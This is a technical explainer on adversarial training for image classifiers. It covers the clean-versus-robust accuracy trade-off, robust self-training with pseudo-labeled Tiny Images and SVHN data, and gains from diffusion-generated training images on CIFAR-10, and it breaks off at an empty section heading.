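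The identity condition matters because minimizing Euclidean length treats all directions alike, while clean error weights them by Σ. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore attribute the rise in clean error to a mismatch between the estimator's inductive bias and the input distribution. They also prove that a large rise requires θ* to be substantially longer than the standard estimator. This makes precise the staircase example's requirement that the true function be more complicated than the standard solution. A separate construction shows that the effect also occurs when the estimator minimizes the sum of absolute weights instead of Euclidean length.

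In the staircase problem, directions with large eigenvalues are slow waves that set the curve's overall shape, and directions with small eigenvalues are fast waves that set its fine detail. A perturbed point next to a training example contains both kinds of wave. Fitting that point gets the fine detail right but makes the overall shape less accurate, and mistakes in the overall shape add more to the test error. Real images plausibly have a similar structure, since broad patterns of light and colour account for much more of their variation than pixel-level detail does, but the theorem does not prove that neural networks fail in this way.

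Robust self-training provably avoids the rise in clean error in this linear setting.

### The gap at different training-set sizes

To see whether real images follow the same pattern, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a fairly small network, WRN-40-2, on subsets of CIFAR-10. They divided the training set by 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 40, giving sizes from 50,000 images down to 1,250. At each size they trained one network normally and others adversarially at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, so each accuracy gap compares networks trained on the same number of images.

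Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap shrank as the training set grew, as in the staircase simulations. For the full 50,000 images, the 2020 paper gives exact accuracies at the two smallest budgets. The table compares them with the earlier figures for a much wider network at the usual budget.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Gap | Robust accuracy at that budget (PGD) |
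|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | WRN-40-2 | 94.63% | 94.15% | 0.48 points | 85.59% |
| 2/255 | WRN-40-2 | 94.63% | 92.69% | 1.94 points | 77.87% |
| 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' wide network | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 points | 45.8% |

Doubling the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 2/255 quadrupled the accuracy gap. The subset experiment used budgets of at most 4/255, so it measured the gap on a much easier problem than most papers study.

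The pattern also does not hold for very small training sets. With about 100 images, the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate on clean images than the standard one, though both had poor accuracy. The gap therefore seems to widen and then narrow as data are added, and Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that their staircase example does not reproduce the initial widening.

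In later experiments, adversarial training also did most of its damage when there were few training examples. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (2022) reports that adversarial training on small samples raised clean error enough to outweigh the gain in robustness, so robust error was higher than with standard training. With more examples, adversarial training gave lower robust error than standard training. These results are for CIFAR-10 with attacks that mask part of the image, rather than the ℓ∞ perturbations in the table.

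### From a shrinking gap to no gap

In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolated that more training data should eliminate the trade-off on CIFAR-10. In 2020 they were more cautious, writing that the measurements suggest the trade-off "could disappear with infinite data" and concluding that it remains an open question whether enough unlabeled data would remove it completely.

The curve supports the claim that a shortage of data causes part of the gap, because the gap shrinks as data are added. It is much weaker evidence that enough data would remove the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a gap falls from 6 points at 1,250 images to 2 points at 50,000. These two values fit both a curve that falls toward zero by the same factor each time the data double and a curve that levels off at 1 point. Between 1,250 and 50,000 images, the curves differ by at most about a quarter of a point, which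 is roughly the sampling error of an accuracy measured on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They would therefore be hard to distinguish in an experiment on CIFAR-10's own images. Even with ten times the data, the predicted gaps would be 1.0 and 1.4 points.

Even the curve that reaches zero falls very slowly. In this illustration, cutting the gap from 2 percentage points to 0.2 would take more than 100 million images.

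The measurements also stop at 4/255, half the usual budget, because Raghunathan and colleagues' small network could not fit the attacked training images at larger budgets. At 8/255, such a network would lose accuracy partly because it lacks capacity, which more data would not fix. The much wider network did fit its attacked training images at 8/255, but Raghunathan and colleagues did not measure how its gap changes with training-set size.

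Theorem 1 does not fill this hole, because it has no formula for how the gap of a deep network shrinks as data grow. It describes linear regression with perfect labels, squared error and a known rule for choosing among solutions, and it compares two estimators on one fixed set of points. In the linear model the gap is certain to vanish as data grow, because the model can represent the truth and the perturbations never change the answer. Researchers disagree about whether both conditions hold for neural networks and photographs. Where they fail, or where the training objective itself favours a less accurate solution, the gap can remain even with unlimited data, as *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves for one family of models.

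There is some direct evidence that perturbations of the usual sizes do not change an image's correct class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes lie further apart than the perturbation sizes used in experiments, and proves that some classifier is both accurate and robust whenever classes are separated in this way. This counts against the explanation that no such classifier exists, but it does not show how many images a network would need to find one.

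Whether more data lowers an adversarially trained model's clean test loss can depend on the attacker's strength. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, prove that more data steadily lowers this loss when the attacker is weak. When the attacker is strong, more data raises it, except perhaps at the very start. With an attacker of intermediate strength, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again. Chen and colleagues work out when extra data finally starts to narrow the gap between adversarially trained and standard models, for Gaussian and Bernoulli data models.

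Raghunathan and colleagues interpret the strong-attacker results as cases where the perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, which their theory excludes. With a weak attacker, the gap first widens and then closes completely, much as it does in their experiments. But a measured curve that falls for a stretch also fits the intermediate case, where more data can later make results worse. All of these results concern simple models, and researchers still treat the behaviour of adversarial training on finite data as an open problem. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, proves new finite-sample guarantees under its own assumptions.

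Even if finite data were the whole explanation, the amount of data required could be too large to obtain. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a setting where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an exponential number of examples. On datasets including CIFAR-10, they found that robust performance depended mainly on the amount of training data. They also found directions in which the data vary little that help a standard classifier generalize but that a robust one cannot use. If robust classifiers have to do without this information, they may permanently lose some of the clean accuracy it provides, unless more data lets them find a substitute elsewhere in the image.

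## The view that unlabeled images can replace labeled ones

If the accuracy gap comes from a shortage of data, the cost of closing it depends on whether the missing images need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) argued that most of them do not. Uesato and colleagues independently made the same argument that year, using almost the same method. Both groups aimed to raise robust accuracy, and Raghunathan and colleagues studied the effect on clean accuracy a year later.

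### What the labels are for

A robust classifier must classify an image correctly and keep the same prediction under attack, and only the first requires a label to check. Uesato and colleagues divide robust error in much the same way as Zhang and colleagues and note that boundary error, which comes from predictions that change under attack, is the larger part. It made up about 41 of the 54 percentage points of robust error in Mądry and colleagues' network, and unlabeled images can help reduce it.

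Labels still matter for the rest, but CIFAR-10 already has enough of them to train an accurate standard network. That network has no robustness, but it classifies about 96% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it can label additional images for training a robust network. Most research on learning from unlabeled data instead deals with datasets that have so few labels that even clean accuracy is poor.

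### The four losses of robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues call their method robust self-training (RST). They train a standard network on the labeled images, use it to assign fixed pseudo-labels to the unlabeled images, and then run adversarial training on both sets.

Raghunathan and colleagues write the loss in the last step as a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\min_\theta\;\; a\,L_{\text{clean}}^{\text{lab}}(\theta) + b\,L_{\text{robust}}^{\text{lab}}(\theta) + c\,L_{\text{clean}}^{\text{pseudo}}(\theta) + e\,L_{\text{robust}}^{\text{pseudo}}(\theta)$$

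| | Clean term | Robust term |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images | Match the true label on the unmodified image | Match it, or keep the prediction the same, under the worst perturbation |
| Pseudo-labeled images | Match the standard network's prediction on the unmodified image | Match it, or keep the prediction the same, under the worst perturbation |

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training trains a model to predict an image's label even when the image is perturbed, while TRADES trains it to make the same prediction for the perturbed image as for the original. Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss with a penalty weight of 6. They filled half of every training batch with labeled images and half with pseudo-labeled ones. They had ten times as many pseudo-labeled images, so each counted a tenth as much as a labeled one.

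Uesato and colleagues used unlabeled images in two ways. Their fixed-target version trains against pseudo-labels, as RST does. Their online-target version has no pseudo-labels and only penalises the network when its current prediction changes under attack. Combining the two gave the best results.

### How the proofs use pseudo-labels

Both groups tested the idea on Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, in which robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as clean learning. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labeled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabeled ones are enough for at most 1% robust error with high probability. The fully labeled method needs the same number of examples, apart from the constant.

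Carmon and colleagues used a noisier version, where a learner needs n₀ labeled examples, not just one, to get clean error down to a third. Their supervised and self-trained classifiers both reach a robust error of 0.1%, and the sufficient numbers of examples are

$$n \ge 4\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\ \text{(all labeled)}, \qquad \tilde n \ge 288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\ \text{(unlabeled, plus } n_0 \text{ labels)}$$

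Self-training thus needs up to 72 times as many inputs, but the number of labels no longer grows with the dimension d.

The proof shows why even a classifier that is wrong a third of the time can produce useful labels.

1. The averaging classifier trained on n₀ labeled examples assigns a pseudo-label ỹ to each unlabeled input x̃.
2. The final classifier is the average of the products ỹx̃. Each input is its class centre plus noise, so a correct pseudo-label contributes θ* to the average and a wrong one contributes −θ*.
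3. The average is therefore γθ* plus averaged noise, where γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. With a third of them wrong, γ is about ⅓. The proof needs only γ ≥ ⅙, which holds with high probability.
4. The noise shrinks as unlabeled inputs accumulate, and the average points more and more nearly in the direction of θ*. A linear classifier's decisions depend only on that direction, so the factor γ does no harm by itself.

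Wrong pseudo-labels weaken the signal but don't bias it toward a wrong answer. If they shrink the signal to a fraction γ of its original strength, the learner needs 1/γ² times as many inputs to compensate, or 36 times as many at γ = ⅙. Looser bounds on the noise double this multiplier to 72.

The noise in an input also affects the pseudo-label the classifier gives it, which could keep the noise from averaging out. But the classifier's output depends on the input along only one direction. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out just as it would with true labels.

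The Gaussian model suits this method unusually well. Its inputs form two clouds placed symmetrically around the origin, so a learner could find the line between their centres without labels and would need labels only to know which end is +1. Photographs of cats and dogs don't separate so neatly. The model also has no accuracy gap, so these theorems explain how unlabeled data can raise robust accuracy but not what happens to clean accuracy.

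### Clean accuracy in linear regression

Raghunathan and colleagues addressed clean accuracy in the linear regression setting where they had shown that fitting correctly labeled perturbations can raise clean error. Their Theorem 2 states that RST avoids this:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) \le L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}), \qquad L_{\text{robust}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) = L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})$$

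RST is never less accurate on clean inputs than the standard estimator that supplied the pseudo-labels, and an attacker cannot make it any worse. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The true answer is a linear function of the input, and the model is linear too.
- The labels contain no noise.
- Every perturbation is consistent, for unlabeled inputs as well as labeled ones.
- Unlabeled data are unlimited, so the learner knows the covariance matrix Σ exactly.

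The true weights θ* then give zero loss on three of the four terms, because they fit the labeled points exactly and their predictions do not change under any allowed perturbation of a labeled or an unlabeled input. The theorem's version of RST therefore requires these three losses to be zero. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so RST only makes the fourth loss, the clean loss on pseudo-labeled inputs, as small as the other requirements permit.

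That remaining loss is the average squared difference between RST's predictions and the standard estimator's. With unlimited unlabeled inputs it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde x^\top\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - \tilde x^\top\theta)^2\big] = (\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - \theta)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - \theta)$$

In the key step of the proof, the pseudo-labels pull the solution toward the standard estimator, and Σ makes this pull strongest in the directions where a wrong weight would reduce clean accuracy most. The augmented estimator in the earlier analysis minimized Euclidean length and had no such pull.

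Geometry explains why clean error cannot rise. Clean error is the squared distance from an estimate to θ*, with Σ as the measure of distance. RST picks the estimate closest to the standard one, in the same distance, among all estimates that meet the three requirements. Those requirements are linear equations, so the permitted estimates form a flat surface, and θ* lies on it. The shortest path from the standard estimator to the surface meets it at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

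$$L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) = L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) + (\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - \hat\theta_{\text{rst}})^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - \hat\theta_{\text{rst}})$$

The last term cannot be negative, so moving to the surface never raises clean error. Robust and clean error are equal because, under the requirements, a perturbation changes neither RST's prediction nor the true answer.

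### The three-dimensional example with RST

In the earlier example, θ* = (1, 0, 1), the only training point was (0, 0, 1), and errors in the second weight counted five times as much as errors in the first. The standard estimator gave (0, 0, 1), with clean error 1.0. Also fitting the perturbed point (1, 1, 0) changed the estimate to (½, ½, 1) and raised the clean error to 1.5.

RST and the estimator that fits the perturbed point must meet the same conditions. The third weight must be 1, and the first two must add up to 1 so that the prediction stays the same when the input moves from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0). The two methods differ only in how they split that sum between the first two weights.

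1. RST looks for the division closest to the standard estimator, whose first two weights are both 0. It minimizes θ₁² + 5θ₂² subject to θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.
2. Moving the second weight costs five times as much as moving the first, so the best choice makes the first weight five times as large. The result is (5/6, 1/6, 1).
3. Each of the first two weights is now off by 1/6. The clean error is 1 × 1/36 + 5 × 1/36 = 1/6.

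RST's clean error is one sixth of the standard estimator's and one ninth of the error of the estimator without the pull. The distance RST moved is 25/36 + 5/36 = 5/6, which accounts for the improvement, because adding RST's error of 1/6 gives the standard estimator's error of 1.

The pseudo-labels in this example are poor because the standard estimator ignores the first coordinate, so it mislabels any input where that coordinate isn't zero. RST is still far more accurate than the standard estimator because it also requires predictions to stay the same under a perturbation. The unlabeled inputs show that the second coordinate varies more than the first, but they add no new correct labels.

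Likewise, in the staircase problem, the standard estimator's straight line gives the unlabeled input x = 9 the label 9, and RST fits a flat step at about that height instead of staying at the height of the last training example.

In this linear setting, the unlabeled inputs would not improve the standard estimator, because it already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly. Theorem 2 is therefore a fair comparison, but its assumptions are its weak point. If some perturbations changed the true answer, θ* would no longer lie on the surface and the Pythagorean argument would fail. Neural networks also meet the assumptions only approximately. Practical RST weights the four losses against each other, and a network whose predictions are stable around its training images may not be stable around new ones.

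### Selecting 500,000 images from Tiny Images

To test RST on CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues needed unlabeled images that resemble CIFAR-10's. They took them from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million colour pictures gathered through keyword searches on image search engines and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of this collection.

Most of the collection shows none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the search keywords don't reliably indicate what a picture contains. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh class, "not CIFAR-10", on the CIFAR-10 training set and a million random images whose keywords don't occur in CIFAR-10. It distinguished the two sources with 93.8% accuracy.

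They next removed every image nearly identical to a CIFAR-10 test image, which left about 66 million candidates. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 candidates that the classifier assigned to it most confidently, for a total of 500,000 images.

Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90–95% of the selected images are relevant, though many of those chosen as frogs and deer show something else. They did not refine the selection further, partly because unlabeled data in other applications would also contain irrelevant images. A separate standard network, trained only on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% accurate on its test set, then assigned the pseudo-labels.

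### Clean and robust accuracy with the extra images

Raghunathan and colleagues used the same 500,000 images and compared standard and robust accuracy for two forms of adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy against versions of PGD at 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
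| RST with PGD adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| RST with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

RST raised both clean and robust accuracy, by 4.5 and 12.7 points with PGD training and by 5.7 and 7.7 points with TRADES. The clean-accuracy gap to the standard network in the table fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points with PGD training and from 11.2 to 5.5 with TRADES, so it closed by slightly more than half in each case. That standard network was trained without the extra images, though, and one trained with them reaches 96.4%.

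The comparison is imperfect because Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images, whereas RST with PGD training gives equal weight to clean and attacked ones. Training on clean images as well usually raises clean accuracy but somewhat lowers robustness, so it may explain part of the 4.5 points but is unlikely to explain the large gain in robust accuracy.

For TRADES, Carmon and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 84.9% with the same robust accuracy of 55.4%, which would make the gain in clean accuracy 4.8 points, not 5.7. That model was also somewhat larger than the one they used for RST. To check whether the extra images were responsible, they trained the RST network with TRADES and early stopping on the 50,000 labeled images alone. It reached 84.5% clean and 54.1% robust accuracy. With the extra images, the same network reached 89.7% and 62.5% under the same attack, which they had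 tuned to do the most damage to RST.

The extra images also prevented robust overfitting, but altering the labeled images did not have the same effect. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2%, while AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of distortions, left it almost unchanged at 47.4%. Both techniques clearly help standard training.

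Uesato and colleagues tested their models with a stronger attack than PGD. The models trained with extra images from Tiny Images still reached 56.30% robust accuracy, up from the best earlier result of 52.58%. Carmon and colleagues compared these models with their own and found that robust accuracies were within about a point under one PGD attack, while the Carmon models had clean accuracy about three points higher. The training losses, network sizes and image selection all differed, so the cause of the gap in clean accuracy is unknown.

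Carmon and colleagues also measured robustness that no attack can overturn. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added and outputs the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change it. Adding the 500,000 images raised guaranteed accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. Weak attacks therefore can't explain the improvement in robustness, at least at this smaller perturbation size.

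### Smaller budgets, fewer labels and rotations

At small perturbation budgets, RST removed adversarial training's loss of clean accuracy relative to a standard network trained only on the labeled images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, on the small WRN-40-2 network, RST raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 94.15% to 95.58% at 1/255 and from 92.69% to 95.15% at 2/255, compared with 94.63% for the standard network. Robust accuracy rose by 3.2 and 5.6 points, respectively.

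They repeated the comparison with 5,000 to 50,000 labeled images. RST had lower clean error than standard training at every size, and its improvement over plain adversarial training was about three times as large with few labels as with many. This fits their explanation that the gap comes from having finite data.

RST also helped in a setting where adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy. When the attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width, training on the worst of ten random transformations raises clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. RST raised clean accuracy further, to 95.8%, although its pull toward the standard network might have cancelled the earlier gain. It also raised robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

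Carmon and colleagues tested how many labels RST needs by hiding the labels of most of CIFAR-10 and adding those images to the unlabeled set. With 8,000 labels, RST was as robust as the best method that used all 50,000, and with 2,000 it was about two points worse. When labels were this scarce, the robust network was also slightly more accurate on clean images than the standard network that had labeled its data, as in the three-dimensional example. However, the experiment relied on more labels than these counts suggest, because the classifier that had selected the 500,000 unlabeled images was trained on all 50,000 labels.

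Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both the labeled and unlabeled images from CIFAR-10. Adding 32,000 unlabeled images to 4,000 labeled ones raised robust accuracy from 32.5% to 54.1%, about 94% of the gain from adding the same images with their true labels.

### Consistency without pseudo-labels

Carmon and colleagues tested whether stable predictions on unlabeled images are enough without pseudo-labels. They kept the labeled losses and the stability penalty on the 500,000 unlabeled images but dropped the clean loss on pseudo-labels. Clean accuracy was 83.2%, slightly below TRADES with no extra images, and robust accuracy was 56.5%, about one percentage point above it. RST, which kept that loss, reached 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy on the same network and images.

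A stability penalty measures whether a network's predictions change under attack, not whether they are correct. A network that labels a frog as a deer both with and without an attack gets no penalty. The three-dimensional example has the same weakness. Without the pull toward the standard estimator, the only remaining requirement is that the first two weights add up to 1, and the shortest solution is again (½, ½, 1), with clean error 1.5.

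Carmon and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The pseudo-labels are accurate, so fixing them in advance gives the network reliable targets. A robust network also never reaches high clean accuracy, so its own changing predictions are a poor guide for further training. They also tried adding a term that rewards confident predictions on unlabeled images, which often helps standard networks. On a smaller network, it lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and at the largest weight they tried, clean accuracy fell to 19.1%.

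The stability penalty helps more when there are few labels. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabeled images, Uesato and colleagues gained 12.9 points of robust accuracy from the online-target version of the penalty alone. Pseudo-labels still did better when there were many unlabeled images.

The idea that robustness needs inputs more than labels holds for robust accuracy, but improving clean accuracy required a clean target for each new image. A standard network can supply that target, so the images need no human labels.

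### Removing the labels from SVHN

CIFAR-10 has no large reserve of labeled images, so researchers cannot compare pseudo-labels with true labels there at the same scale. SVHN, a collection of house-number images, allows that comparison because its core training set of about 73,000 images and its extra set of 531,000 easier ones are all labeled. Carmon and colleagues trained on the core set alone, on both sets with pseudo-labels for the extra images, and on both sets with true labels. They used a budget of 4/255 because adversarial training at 8/255 gave weak and erratic results.

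| Training images | Standard, clean | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled | 96.6% | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labeled and 531,000 pseudo-labeled | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labeled | 98.2% | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The adversarially trained network gained 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 11.1 points of robust accuracy, and replacing the true labels with pseudo-labels reduced each gain by 0.4 points. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the images. The true labels mattered more for the standard network, which lost 1.1 points without them.

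The standard and adversarial columns use the same network, so the two accuracies in each row can be compared directly. The gap between them is 1.9 points on the core set, zero with pseudo-labels and 0.7 with true labels. The gap is zero with pseudo-labels partly because they limit the standard network's accuracy, so 0.7 is the fairer estimate of the gap that remains when both networks have the best data available. However, SVHN is an easy dataset, and the perturbation budget is half the usual one on CIFAR-10.

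### Wrong pseudo-labels and unsuitable images

A robust network trained on pseudo-labels also learns from the standard network's labeling mistakes. On SVHN, the standard network mislabeled only 1.6% of the extra images. The CIFAR-10 labeler was 96.0% accurate on test images, but its labels for the Tiny Images pictures are probably worse, since some of those pictures belong to none of the ten classes. The robust networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments had clean accuracies of 89.7% and 91.8%. Wrong pseudo-labels may account for some of the gap between these figures and the labeler's 96.0%, but the SVHN result suggests that most of it has another cause.

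Irrelevant images mattered less in experiments than in theory. Carmon and colleagues extended their Gaussian model so that only some of the unlabeled inputs carry any signal. If half do, self-training needs four times as many unlabeled inputs in total, and twice as many relevant ones, as when all do. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they replaced growing shares of the 500,000 images with random pictures from Tiny Images. With 80% relevant images, adversarial training did about as well as with the original images, and with 50% it still gained noticeably. Using only random pictures brought a negligible gain but did no harm.

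Random pictures from the same collection are a mild test, because they share CIFAR-10's size, source and processing. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved upper and lower bounds on how much unlabeled images from a different distribution can reduce the need for labeled data. They also found settings where images from a shifted distribution help more than images from the original one. SVHN's extra set may be an example, since its images are easier than the test images and the labeler therefore made fewer mistakes on them.

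### The supply of suitable images

CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, a collection hundreds of times its size, and few datasets have such a source. Even Tiny Images had few suitable pictures beyond the 500,000 that Carmon and colleagues used, because images lower in their ranking were less relevant, so they could test smaller amounts but not larger ones. Adding 100,000 unlabeled images gave about half the gain of adding 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns. With 40,000, adversarial training did worse than with none, probably because they had not adjusted the training settings for so small a set, and they warn against reading a trend into these results.

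Researchers can no longer properly repeat these experiments because the creators of Tiny Images withdrew the collection in 2020. It contained derogatory category names and offensive pictures, and they judged that the 80 million images were too many and too small to check by hand. They asked people who had copies to delete them.

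## Generated images: the method and the measured gains

After the creators of Tiny Images withdrew it, researchers needed another source of CIFAR-10 images, and in 2021 several groups began generating their own. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, sampled new images from it, and ran adversarial training on both sets of images.

Adversarial training with generated images has since surpassed training with extra real images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a network to 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. The best comparable network trained with extra real images from Tiny Images had reached 92.23% and 66.56%. They trained their generator only on the 50,000 images in the classifier's own training set.

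### From 50,000 images to 50 million

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Researchers train the model by adding random noise of varying strength to real images and having it recover the originals.

Wang and colleagues used EDM (elucidating diffusion model), a 2022 design that needs about 20 denoising steps. Earlier work on robustness mostly used DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model). The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely generated images match real ones, with lower scores being better. On CIFAR-10, EDM scores 1.82 and DDPM 3.28, although people cannot see the difference.

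The procedure of Wang and colleagues has six steps:

1. They take an EDM generator trained on the 50,000 labeled images. It is class-conditional, meaning that they can ask it for a particular class, such as frogs.
2. They sample 500,000 images of each class, five million in all. This takes about 11 hours on four A100 graphics processors.
3. They label each image with the class they asked for.
4. A standard WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 scores each image by how confidently it recognizes the class. They keep the top 20% in each class, which leaves one million images. They do this only for the one-million set and keep every image in larger sets.
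5. They fill each training batch with original and generated images in a fixed ratio. The share of originals is 0.3 with one million generated images and 0.2 with more.
6. They train with TRADES at a penalty weight of 5, for between 400 and 2,400 epochs. They also keep a running average of the network's weights during training and use the averaged network as the final classifier.

The loss has the same form as in robust self-training, with generated images in place of unlabeled ones. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used a DDPM generator that could not generate images of a chosen class, so it needed a standard classifier to label them.

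An epoch is always 50,000 images, however large the generated set is. At a ratio of 0.2, 10,000 of these are originals and 40,000 are generated. Over 2,000 epochs, the network trains on 80 million generated images, counting repeats. If the generated set holds 50 million images, the network trains on each one once or twice and on each original about 400 times.

Training takes much more compute than generating the images. An epoch of WRN-70-16 took about ten minutes on eight A100s, so 2,000 epochs take roughly two weeks.

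### The first results, in 2021

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained WRN-28-10 networks with a million images from each of several generators. DDPM images raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points over training on the originals alone. Images from BigGAN, which was trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, raised it by 1.55 points, and images from VDVAE, another type of generator, raised it by 1.07. Training only on the million DDPM images also gave higher robust accuracy than training only on the 50,000 originals.

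In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) likewise found that diffusion models helped more than generators like BigGAN. They improved the results further by selecting generated images by score. Their WRN-34-10, trained with ten million generated images, has 86.68% clean and 60.27% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

Later that year, Gowal and colleagues measured how much label accuracy matters. They replaced their usual labeler, which was 95.68% accurate on CIFAR-10's test images, with one that was only 74.47% accurate. Adding a million DDPM images still raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from about 54.4% to 58.15%.

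Gowal and colleagues also tried a very crude generator. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images and sampled 100,000 blurry pictures. Mixing in one generated image for every four originals raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as switching to TRADES does. Among the better generators, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15) but raised robust accuracy by 3.73 points, less than DDPM did, so the gains did not simply follow FID. They suspected that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorized the training set.

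Their largest experiment used 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. ResNet-18 reached 58.50% robust accuracy, more than the far larger WRN-70-16 had reached without extra data. Between the runs with one million and 100 million images, WRN-70-16's clean accuracy rose from 86.94% to 88.74% and its robust accuracy from 63.58% to 66.10%. These gains are modest for a hundredfold increase in images, and training also lasted five times as long.

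### WRN-70-16 with real and generated images

The table shows results for one architecture, WRN-70-16, on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. The real images come from Tiny Images. CutMix is a data augmentation method that pastes part of one training image into another.

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% | 512 | 200 |
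| Real | 91.10% | 65.87% | – | – |
| Real, with CutMix | 92.23% | 66.56% | – | – |
| 1 million from DDPM, with CutMix | 88.54% | 64.20% | 1,024 | 800 |
| 100 million from DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% | 1,024 | 2,000 |
| 1 million from EDM | 91.98% | 65.54% | 512 | 400 |
| 5 million from EDM | 92.58% | 67.92% | 512 | 800 |
| 50 million from EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% | 1,024 | 2,000 |

The settings come from Wang and colleagues, whose comparison leaves out models with real extra data.

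DDPM images matched real ones on robust accuracy but not on clean accuracy. A network trained with 100 million DDPM images had 0.2 points higher robust accuracy and 2.4 points lower clean accuracy than the first network trained with real images. With one million EDM images, clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher than with real images and robust accuracy was 0.3 points lower. These differences in robust accuracy are too small to mean much on 10,000 test images. One million EDM images gave lower clean and robust accuracy than the stronger network that combined real images with CutMix, but five million gave higher accuracy on both measures.

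Besides data, the rows differ in batch size and epochs, both of which affect accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on five million generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 added 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 points of robust accuracy. The difference between the one-million and 50-million rows therefore combines the effects of more images, a larger batch and five times as many epochs.

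Comparing networks with the same training length is a fairer test of the generators. In 2022, Pang, Lin and colleagues trained WRN-70-16 with a million DDPM images, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs, and reached 88.57% clean and 63.74% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the same settings with a million EDM images, and their clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher and their robust accuracy 1.8 points higher. The training losses differed, but the result suggests that better generated images help clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

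The comparison with real images also sets about half a million real images against up to 50 million generated ones. Results on the smaller WRN-28-10 allow a comparison at similar quantities. The best 2020 network with real extra images has 89.48% clean and 62.76% robust accuracy on RobustBench. With 500,000 EDM images, Wang and colleagues reached 90.76% clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy. In similar numbers, EDM images were therefore at least as useful as images selected from Tiny Images.

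The first row of the table is also a weak baseline. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% robust accuracy without any extra data by combining data augmentation with weight averaging. Training with 50 million generated images raises robust accuracy by 13.6 points over the first row but by 10.6 points over this result.

In the table, clean accuracy rises 8 points, from 85.29% to 93.25%. The standard WRN-28-10 on RobustBench is only 1.5 points higher, at 94.78%, but it is much smaller than WRN-70-16 and was trained without generated images, so the gap to a comparable standard network may be larger.

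### More images or longer training

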